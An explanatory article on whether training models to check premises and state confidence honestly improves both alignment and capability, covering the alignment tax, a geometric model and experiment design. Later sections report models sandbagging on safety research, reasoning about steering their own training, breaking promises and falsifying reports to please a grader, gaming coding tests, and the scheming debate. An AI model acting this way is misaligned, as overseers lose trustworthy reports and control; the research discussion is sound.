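# Can one training change improve both alignment and capability? The evidence from training models to question what they are told

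## What the question is and the terms it uses

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to make it more aligned and more capable. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend, which includes being honest about what it knows. Capability is how well a model can perform a task, and researchers measure it with tests in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. Many people in the field have expected that making a model more aligned would make it somewhat less capable.

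Some researchers claim that training a model to question its inputs, check premises, criticise answers or state its confidence honestly makes it both safer and better at reasoning in general. These methods have no settled name, but "epistemic training" is a convenient one for any training that rewards how a model handles evidence.

### A word problem with a number missing

A maths problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and asks how far he runs in a week. The answer is 540 metres. If the problem leaves out the length of the sprints, one model might assume 100 metres and answer 900, while another might point out that the length is missing and ask for it. The second reply is clearly better, but it is less clear whether the model that gave it is more aligned, more capable or both.

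Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built 582 problems of this kind by removing one numerical condition from questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Let $F(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to a question $Q$ that follow logically from the premises $P$. They count a premise $P_i$ as missing when the full problem has exactly one answer, $|F(P,Q)| = 1$, and the problem without it does not, $|F(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$. The ideal response is to notice quickly that a premise is missing, then either ask for it or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

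Fan and colleagues call this skill critical thinking and treat its absence as a flaw in reasoning. Alignment researchers had already counted the same behaviour as part of alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and lists asking for necessary details under "helpful".

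Both labels partly fit, because a model can fail here in two ways. It can miss the gap, or it can detect the gap and answer anyway. Fan and colleagues found signs of each. GPT-4o pointed out the gap in 46.9% of the altered school problems but in only 15.4% of a set adapted from competition mathematics, where detecting a missing condition takes substantial mathematical work. That difference looks like a limit of ability. The reasoning models of early 2025, which write out long chains of steps before answering, often noted the missing premise early in those steps but carried on. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, abstained on just 16.5% of the school problems, though it generated an average of more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments) on each. This looks more like a failure to use an ability the models had. These rates don't show how current models perform, but the distinction between the two failures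 is still useful.

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. Either can raise a test score, and the score alone is not enough to tell which did.

Calibration raises a similar difficulty. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Askell and colleagues count this as part of honesty. They also say that, of their tests, the honesty tests were probably the most correlated with capability. Those tests partly measured accuracy, and whether an answer is honest depends on what the model knows. A model that learned more facts without becoming more honest would therefore have scored higher on them.

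### Two ways to train the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a response $y$ after a prompt $x$. For an example response $y^*$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of the example more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To teach premise checking this way, someone writes replies that point out the missing sprint length, or has another model generate them. The model picks up their tone and layout along with their content, and that is a risk. Askell and colleagues warned that copying the answers of a humble-sounding expert is not enough for honesty, because the copied humility may not match what the model itself knows.

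In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers and an automatic check decides which of them earn a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, introduced the method under this name. Training seeks the parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right].$$

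Here $v(x,y)$ is a fixed positive number if the answer passes the check and zero otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty for drifting is.

The check returns only a number. It contains no better answer for the model to copy, so the algorithm has to work with the answers the model happened to sample. It shifts the parameters in the direction

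$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ is how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage makes that answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute this weight, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and estimates the advantages from the group, a procedure that *DéjàQ* (2026) describes.

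Suppose a model samples eight answers to the intact problem about James, and two of them reach the correct answer, 540. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the group average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, before any rescaling. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more probable, including the reasoning steps that led to 540, and every token of the other six less probable. If all eight answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the reward would not have changed the model.

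A model that never points out a missing number cannot be rewarded for doing so, which is one reason developers usually begin with supervised examples and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model whatever the check rewards. If every training problem has a numerical solution, saying that a number is missing is never rewarded, while a guess sometimes is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists miscalibration and reduced abstention among the side effects that accompany gains in reasoning. Epistemic training can use the same method with a check that rewards "the length is missing" when the length is missing.

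Transfer is a change in performance on tasks that differ from the training tasks. An out-of-distribution test measures it using a subject, format or required skill that the training data lacked. Better scores on the training tasks may not carry over to other tasks. *Tulu 3*, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, and the model's scores on the matching tests rose by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points. The model's average over all twelve tests rose by only 0.4 points because the other nine scores fell by about 0.2 points on average.

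### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up to make a model aligned. According to the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates it as a general test score before safety training minus the score afterwards, so a negative tax means the score went up. Leike preferred to measure it as the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the baseline. For example, if the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline, the tax is 100%.

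A development tax is the money, staff time and computation that go into the alignment work. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used aligned model, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the infrastructure existed. The debate over epistemic training is about performance rather than these two taxes, since a method could raise every test score and still be expensive or slow.

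Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers could move to a less aligned rival.

InstructGPT is also the standard historical example of a performance tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses contractors wrote. They then had contractors rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Unlike reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it takes its reward from a learned estimate of human preference. People preferred the results by a wide margin, and even chose the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

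Even so, scores on several standard tests fell. To remedy this, the team also trained the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's original pretraining data at every step of reinforcement learning. The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the largest model, tested with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
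|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, judging whether a conclusion follows (% correct) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The mixture recovered about four fifths of the loss on SQuADv2 and two thirds on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, the mixed model scored 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, so much of the remaining gap may have come from not answering in the expected form. Examples did not remove the loss in the model trained without the mixture, which still scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 69.8.

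RTE scores rose under both versions, and some scores also rose in other early work. Askell and colleagues placed a long prompt of polite, accurate sample conversations in front of their coding models. The smaller models wrote worse code with the prompt, but the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this was purely elicitation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split after RLHF. Small models had what the paper called severe alignment taxes, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models had "alignment bonuses" on tests without worked examples. With worked examples in the prompt, the larger models' scores stayed level, which again suggests that the training had mostly made existing ability easier to reach. OpenAI's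 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT in much the same way. It said the process "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

In recent work, training that improves alignment still sometimes reduces capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved alignment by adding material about AI behaviour to a model's pretraining text, but average benchmark scores fell by 2–4 points. Capability training can also worsen alignment. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that turning ordinary chat models into reasoning models worsened their results on safety, privacy and several other measures of trustworthiness.

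### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that alignment and capability go together can mean any of three things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that alignment training need not reduce capability. A researcher can support it by running a wide set of capability tests before and after training and finding no meaningful drop. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) pursue this goal in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, using a method that restricts safety updates to directions meant to preserve general abilities. The main weakness of such evidence is that training may have reduced an ability that nobody tested.

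A stronger claim is that alignment training can raise capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from 2024, disputes the common view that an alignment tax of zero is the best one can hope for. Testing this claim requires a compute-matched baseline, meaning a comparison model that received the same amount of computation without the change under test. Without one, a higher score might be the result of further training of any kind. If the original model could have reached the same score with a better prompt, users still benefit, but the training has improved elicitation and may have added no new ability.

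The strongest claim is that the improvement extends to tasks unlike the training tasks. If a model trains on school problems with missing numbers, it is hardly surprising that it gets better at spotting missing numbers in other school problems. It would be much more interesting if the model also got better at solving physics problems with nothing missing, or at finding bugs in code.

A well-controlled result can support a broad claim about alignment without showing whether capability also improved. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used a compute-matched baseline and found improvements on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data. Those tests mostly measured things like deception, reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and the safety of health advice, so the improvements are evidence that alignment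 transfers. Finding out whether the model also became better at mathematics would require separate tests.

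## Why one training change might improve both, and the objections

Suppose a developer trains a model on school problems with missing numbers, and the model then scores higher on tests of both honesty and mathematics. This could have happened in three different ways.

The tests may have counted one behaviour twice. If the mathematics test includes some questions with missing information, a model that points out that the length of James's sprints is missing earns marks on both tests. The model has improved, but it has learned only one thing, so the gain in mathematics should vanish on a version of the test without the faulty questions.

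Another possibility is that the training strengthened something that honesty and mathematics both depend on, such as checking one's work. A model that rereads the question before answering is more likely to notice that the length is missing. When nothing is missing, rereading can show the model that it counted only one of James's three weekly training sessions.

The data may instead have taught two unrelated things. Perhaps a stronger model wrote the example replies, objecting to the faulty problems and carefully solving some sound ones. The trained model would then learn to object from one part of the data and to do algebra from the other. InstructGPT's training was a little like this, because it mixed ordinary text with RLHF.

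Only a shared cause supports the strongest claim, that the gains extend to tasks unlike the training tasks. If the safety and capability benchmarks are just counting the same improvement twice, there is no reason to expect fewer bugs in the model's code. If the gains come from a mixed dataset, a developer could remove the objections, keep the solutions and get the same gain in mathematics. Scores on both kinds of benchmark might rise together in all three cases, so a correlation between them doesn't show which explanation is correct. There would be better evidence for a shared cause if a model trained only on faulty problems got better at sound ones, and if both gains shrank when researchers stopped it from rereading.

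Even a shared cause does not guarantee that both scores go up. Training might mostly make a model more cautious, so that it objects to more questions, both faulty and sound. It would then look more honest but less capable.

### A geometric model of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes when alignment and capability help each other and when they conflict. A language model represents the text it processes as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this $d$-dimensional space and each capability to another. Training shifts the representation by a vector of length at most $B$, a limit that stands in for the KL penalty. The safety gain $\Delta_S$ is how far the shift goes along the safety direction, and the capability change $\Delta_C$ is how far it goes along the capability direction.

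Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the two directions. If the shift goes a distance $\Delta_C$ along the capability direction, then by Pythagoras's theorem it can go at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$ at right angles to it. The safety direction has a component of $\cos\alpha$ along the capability direction and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles. Adding the two contributions gives the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability:

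$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

Suppose $B = 1$ and the angle is 60°. With capability held fixed, the largest safety gain is 0.87. If capability rises by 0.5, the safety gain can reach $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$, the maximum for an update of this size. A developer who cared only about safety would therefore raise capability as a side effect, and the alignment tax would be negative. At 120°, the safety gain reaches 1 only if capability falls by 0.5, so the tax is positive.

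| Angle | Capability change when the safety gain is largest | Largest safety gain with capability fixed | Largest equal gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

As the last column shows, an update can raise both alignment and capability by 0.5 even at 120°, where the safest update reduces capability. One training method that improves both is therefore weak evidence about the angle, and so weak evidence that alignment and capability go together. The method may just have found a compromise between two properties that mostly conflict.

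At 0°, the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together and the developer gives up nothing. Young calls the tradeoff at this angle "linear and unavoidable", but the unavoidable sacrifice comes at 180°, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$. At 0°, a developer can't raise safety without also raising capability. That would bother someone who wants safer AI without faster AI progress, but it isn't a tax in the usual sense.

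The same problem affects the paper's "alignment tax rate". For a single capability, the rate is $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$, and squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, although the safest update raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. Young uses the rate to explain why reasoning declines more than other abilities under alignment training, and suggests that reasoning shares machinery with safety-relevant computation. But shared machinery would explain the result equally well if reasoning had improved the most.

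Elsewhere, Young does allow for a negative tax, in a corollary where a capability improvement that points partly towards safety can increase the safety gain. When the capability and safety directions are 60° apart, aiming for a capability gain of 0.3 allows a safety gain of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for no capability gain. But once the capability gain passes 0.87, safety ends up lower than if capability had been held fixed.

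Young also separates overlap caused by the structure of the data from overlap caused by crowding. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. If $m'$ unrelated capabilities point in random directions, crowding adds about $m'/d$ to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.024, and it shrinks as models get wider. Researchers can therefore test whether a task has a real connection to safety by measuring its tax as models grow. The tax levels off if the connection is real and fades if the overlap was only accidental.

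A shared cause would be a real, positive connection of this kind. The alignment bonuses that Bai and colleagues found in larger models are limited evidence for such a connection. Less crowding can reduce an alignment tax towards zero, but it can't produce a bonus without an underlying positive connection. However, elicitation could also explain the bonuses.

### Is alignment a single direction?

The whole model depends on the assumption that each property is a linear direction. To support this, Young cites research which found that refusal of harmful requests lies roughly along one direction inside a language model. But refusal is only one part of alignment, and pointing out a missing number or stating confidence honestly may involve quite different directions.

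Young's own treatment of several safety goals shows why this matters. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between two safety directions, and let $a$ and $b$ be their overlaps with a capability. If the developer holds that capability fixed, the cosine of the effective angle between the two goals becomes

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

Suppose premise checking and calibration are unrelated, so that $\rho = 0$, but each overlaps with reasoning ability by 0.5. Then $\cos\theta = -0.25/0.75$, or about −0.33. The two goals conflict because the developer has ruled out the one kind of change that would help both. A single angle between "alignment" and "capability" would not show this conflict.

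The capability directions are also slopes, because Young defines each one as the direction in which a capability score rises fastest from the model's current representation. A slope predicts the effect of small changes well, but its direction can change during training and depends on the text the model is processing. For example, rereading the question may help with a long word problem but not with a simple sum.

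Some earlier results fit the model. Niu and colleagues' method, for example, amounts to choosing the safest update with capability held fixed. Young doesn't count such results as evidence, since any theory that ranged smoothly from full conflict to independence would fit them equally well. The model is most useful for stating the question precisely. It doesn't determine the angle or give a reason to think the angle for epistemic training is below 90°.

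### The case for seeking a negative tax

The 2024 essay that made the case for a negative alignment tax argued mainly from competition. Its authors expect companies to build highly capable AI whatever alignment researchers prefer, because there is so much money in it. They therefore want methods in which the properties that make a system safe also make it capable. Competitors would adopt such methods voluntarily, even if they cared nothing about safety. The essay compares this to Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones.

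Their main evidence was that the finished GPT-4 was both more useful and more aligned than its base model. One reader raised the double-counting problem, replying that usefulness and alignment measure much the same thing in this case because a model that ignores instructions has neither. In the reader's example of a real alignment tax, the base model would rarely cooperate but would sometimes show great skill, while the aligned version would reliably write beginner's code. InstructGPT's drop in translation scores came closer to this than the GPT-4 comparison did.

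Another reader objected that such techniques are merely dual-use, meaning that people can use them to improve either alignment or capability. Suppose a developer has an AI agent think through the consequences of each action before taking it. The agent could consider whether the action will work, what resources it will use and whether it is ethical. Thinking about ethics takes a little extra time, so that part still has a small positive alignment tax. A competitor could leave it out and keep everything that makes the agent more effective. The reader thought the same was true of RLHF, where a company could tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness without making the model any less capable.

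The authors conceded that it might be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative tax, since a small change in its implementation could produce misaligned behaviour. But they distinguished dual-use methods from methods that people invent for safety and that turn out to be so useful that every company has to adopt them. They thought many methods of the second kind were still undiscovered. Their favourite candidate, still only a proposal, was to build an agent whose own goals include the goals of others, because many social skills may depend on this.

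Their concession weakens the argument from competition quite a lot. Companies adopt whatever gives them an advantage, so if they can remove the alignment part and keep the advantage, the version without the alignment part will spread. How much this matters probably depends on the method. Premise checking looks fairly hard to remove, because customers benefit when a model detects faults in their questions. Honest statements of low confidence might be easier to remove if customers prefer answers that sound sure.

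Another objection was that if a company knows a cheaper way to get the same capability, the money it spends on alignment is still a tax, even if the alignment work raises capability somewhat. The authors answered that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a particular ability. A compute-matched baseline tests part of this empirical claim, but it doesn't account for the cost of staff or of writing special training data.

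Other readers accepted that the gains might be real but doubted that they were good news. They argued that alignment research could raise capability on average while safe advanced AI remained much harder to build than dangerous AI. The authors agreed, and said this was why they were not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. They wanted methods that would draw companies away from other routes to the same capability. They also warned against "safetywashing", or presenting capability work as safety work.

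Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that arguments for capability work as necessary to alignment should meet a higher standard than usual, because companies already have strong reasons to advance capability. The same caution seems right for epistemic training, because a company that makes its model better at reasoning has an obvious reason to say that it also made the model more honest.

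### Metacognition as the shared cause

None of this identifies what the shared cause might be. Seth Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* suggests metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Adding three and negative five is an ordinary cognitive skill. Deciding to double-check the answer is metacognition, and doing so consistently when it is worth the effort is a metacognitive skill. Other examples include keeping track of which conclusions are uncertain, looking for the best case against one's own view and noticing when a question deserves more time.

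Herd thinks that language models are weak at this, and that the weakness contributes to both their errors and their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. A model that looked for flaws in its own argument would catch more mistakes in mathematics, and it might also notice when it had accepted a user's claim without good reason.

The main evidence that models lag behind people comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared the written reasoning of 18 models with records of people thinking aloud about the same problems. By Herd's account, the people thought much more about how to approach a problem than the models did. The models could do this too, but often didn't when it would have helped, and they sometimes repeated checks they had already made. Prompting models to use the kind of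 thinking that suited a problem sometimes improved results and almost as often made them worse. So models seem to have part of the ability already, but prompting doesn't reliably get them to use it.

Herd also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's internal representations whether its answer was correct. The classifiers detected a real signal, but it didn't carry over very well between topics. This bears on Young's assumption too, because correctness seems to have something like a direction within a topic, but perhaps not the same one in every topic. If so, training a model to act on that signal in mathematics might do little for its answers about law or medicine.

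A commenter replying to Herd raised a more basic problem, which is that training often rewards slop, Herd's word for persuasive but wrong answers, because people like reading it. The commenter predicted that if developers improved only a model's metacognition, slop would fall a lot in coding but only slightly in conversation. Herd agreed that the core cause of sycophancy would remain, but expected companies to use models increasingly for work, where correct answers matter more than pleasing ones.

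The disagreement is about why a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Better self-checking should help if the model hasn't detected the mistake, but not if it detected the mistake and agreed anyway, much as some reasoning models detected a missing premise and still answered. If training rewarded agreement, the developer has to change the reward.

Metacognition could also help a model act more consistently on the values it already has. For example, a coding model about to cheat by altering the tests that check its program might recognise that this goes against most of its training and instructions. But Herd says this would not give a model good values. A misaligned system with better metacognition would be more consistently misaligned, and might also be better at hiding it. Herd leans towards thinking the benefits outweigh the risks, but doesn't advocate the work.

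### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

In November 2026, much the same disagreement came up over a proposal to deliberately improve conceptual reasoning, the kind people need for problems where they cannot run an experiment or write a proof, as in much of philosophy. The post *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* argued that developers should improve this ability in AI systems faster than they improve others.

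The appeal is that alignment may depend on this kind of work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, accepts that solving alignment may take a lot of research that is hard to check by experiment or formal methods. AI systems good at coding but poor at such research would speed up AI development more than they helped with safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* adds that fairly ordinary capability work could make models more useful for this research, provided they stay about as aligned as current ones.

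williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, rejects that proviso. In williawa's view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them safe. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. To scheme well, a model would have to work out what it wants, how its developers might respond and how to act consistently across many situations, and much of that is conceptual reasoning. Improving it would bring coherent schemers sooner. It would also bring them at an earlier stage of progress in other abilities, so people would get less safety work out of AI before they had to stop trusting it.

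williawa also holds that conceptual reasoning is almost independent of a model's overall capability. If that is right, leaving it weak costs developers little elsewhere. It would also mean that training in conceptual reasoning is a poor candidate for improving capability in general.

Both sides accept that the proposal might encourage scheming. williawa quotes the original post as calling this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", though its authors still expect the safety benefits to outweigh it. The disagreement depends mainly on what current models would do if they reasoned more coherently.

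The little evidence on this is mixed. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects cases in which recent models showed parts of the reasoning that scheming requires. GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. Fable 5.2 recognized that a published answer was wrong, expected to lose marks for correcting it, and reasoned about how its choice would affect its own training. GLM-5.3 reasoned that dishonest shortcuts could "poison training data" and chose to behave well for that reason. N8 Programs judges that these parts are not yet coherent enough together to count as scheming.

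That is roughly what williawa's argument predicts, since the parts exist but coherence is missing. But the motives N8 Programs describes were mostly benevolent, and more coherent reasoning might simply make such models more reliable. Even so, a model that steers its own training for good reasons still takes a decision away from its developers, who would find it hard to tell good reasons from bad ones.

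The dispute matters for epistemic training because checking premises, finding the weak step in an argument and weighing evidence are all parts of conceptual reasoning. If training in these skills transferred as widely as its supporters hope, it would probably make models better at conceptual reasoning in general, with whatever risks that brings.

### Does capability training improve alignment in return?

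Young's formula treats alignment and capability symmetrically. If a developer uses the whole update to improve capability ($\Delta_C = B$), safety improves by $B\cos\alpha$. At 60° with $B = 1$, this is +0.5, the same as the capability gain from the safest update. So if alignment training raises capability because the two directions are less than 90° apart, capability training should improve alignment too.

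In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capability and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers wanted to know whether the run had increased reward-seeking, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the automatic check on its answers) rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model pursuing a high score behaves identically to one pursuing what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve this, since a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

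Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy of the model trained on documents describing a grader that favoured one way of writing code and users who favoured another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

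The measurement compares how the two copies behave. Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often the model shows a feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and another party $D$ wants the opposite. The gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

and it is positive when the model sides with the grader. The team first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right one, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

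The team tested the o3 checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or European law, with no grader involved, the gap changed little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks.

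Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
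|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

These figures are hard to describe as a single shift toward or away from safety, because the same training made the model look more or less aligned depending on its beliefs about the grader. Between the early and late checkpoints, promise-breaking fell by 15 points when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and rose by 47 points when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test might record only the improvement, particularly if the model could tell that its honesty was being tested.

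The relation is not symmetric, at least in this run. Højmark and colleagues argue that keeping track of the grader is a good general strategy for scoring well, so reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen it. If they are right, reward-seeking is itself a shared cause, but it raises capability scores while making alignment less dependable. Results from two models that learned to cheat on coding tests give this some support. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points after this training, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

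The main limitation is that the o3 results come from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The team also had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. But other research points the same way. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* highlights a study by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, who found that harmless training in mathematics or coding led models to reason their way around their safety rules, for example by assuming that someone who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional.

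None of this rules out a capability gain from alignment training. That direction matters most for epistemic training, and OpenAI's later work on beneficial traits tests it more directly. But it does raise a problem for any epistemic training that uses reinforcement learning. If a check rewards the reply "the length is missing", a model may learn to look for missing information, or it may learn to give whatever reply it predicts the check will reward. The two models would score equally well in training but behave differently when a user asked a faulty question and they predicted that the grader would reward a number.

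## How experiments separate capability from alignment effects

A developer who adopts epistemic training usually changes both the problems a model practises on and the replies that earn a reward. If the model's mathematics score then rises, either change could be responsible. An experiment can separate them by varying the problems and the reward independently. The design below is an ideal. A study can be informative without all of it, but each part that researchers omit leaves another possible explanation for their results.

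### Four groups and a sham group

The researchers start with several copies of one model and write two sets of problems. The neutral set contains only complete problems. One might be the intact problem about James, with an extra question about how many sprints he runs in a week. The answers are 9 sprints and 540 metres. In the epistemic set, half the problems leave out the length of the sprints, so the model can work out only the number of sprints. The other half are complete, because a model trained only on faulty problems could earn every reward by always objecting.

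There are also two rewards. The correctness reward depends only on the model's answers to the parts of a problem that have an answer. The conduct reward is given, whatever the answers, when a reply lists the information the problem depends on and correctly states whether any of it is missing. A model that miscounts the sprints can still earn the conduct reward, and one that counts them correctly but invents a length can still earn the correctness reward. Pairing each kind of problem with each reward gives four groups.

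| Problems | Conduct reward goes to | Correctness reward goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (half lack the length) | Listing what is needed and correctly stating whether the length is there | 9 sprints, plus 540 metres if the problem gives the length |
| Neutral (all complete) | Listing what is needed and stating that nothing is missing | 9 sprints and 540 metres |

All four groups should use the same amount of computation. Giving them the same number of updates may not achieve this, because a model that learns to list its premises writes longer replies. Matching the total number of tokens each group generates and trains on is safer.

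The researchers then test every group on alignment and capability. The capability tests should contain no faulty questions, so that the same behaviour is not counted twice, and some should cover subjects absent from training. Suppose the untrained model scores 70% in mathematics. These invented results show how the four scores would suggest different causes.

| Epistemic problems, conduct reward | Epistemic problems, correctness reward | Neutral problems, conduct reward | Neutral problems, correctness reward | What made the difference |
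|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 76 | 72 | 72 | The epistemic problems, whatever the reward |
| 76 | 72 | 76 | 72 | The conduct reward, whatever the problems |
| 76 | 72 | 72 | 72 | The two in combination |

Statisticians call the last pattern an interaction. If $M_{EC}$ is the mathematics score with epistemic problems and the conduct reward, and $N$ and $T$ stand for neutral problems and the correctness (task) reward, the interaction is

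$$(M_{EC} - M_{ET}) - (M_{NC} - M_{NT}),$$

which is 4 points in the last row and zero in the others.

Real results would probably be less favourable to the conduct reward. The correctness reward trains mathematics directly, so it would be surprising if the conduct reward did better on a mathematics test. But the conduct reward could still raise capability, even if by less than the correctness reward does. To find out whether it does, the researchers need a comparison group that trains just as much without learning when an objection is right.

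A sham group tests whether a gain in mathematics depends on rewarding accurate objections. It gets the same epistemic problems and conduct reward as the real group, except that a coin toss for each problem determines whether the check rewards "the length is missing" or "nothing is missing". Objections earn rewards as often as in the real group, but at random. If the sham group improves in mathematics as much as the real one, the accuracy of the objections made no difference. The gain might have come from the habit of listing what a question depends on, from longer replies or from reinforcement learning of any kind.

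| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Same problems, different reward | The problems taught the skill by themselves |
| Same reward, different problems | The reward would have worked on any problems |
| Equal computation | More training of any kind would have helped |
| Sham group | Questioning more often was enough, whether or not it was justified |
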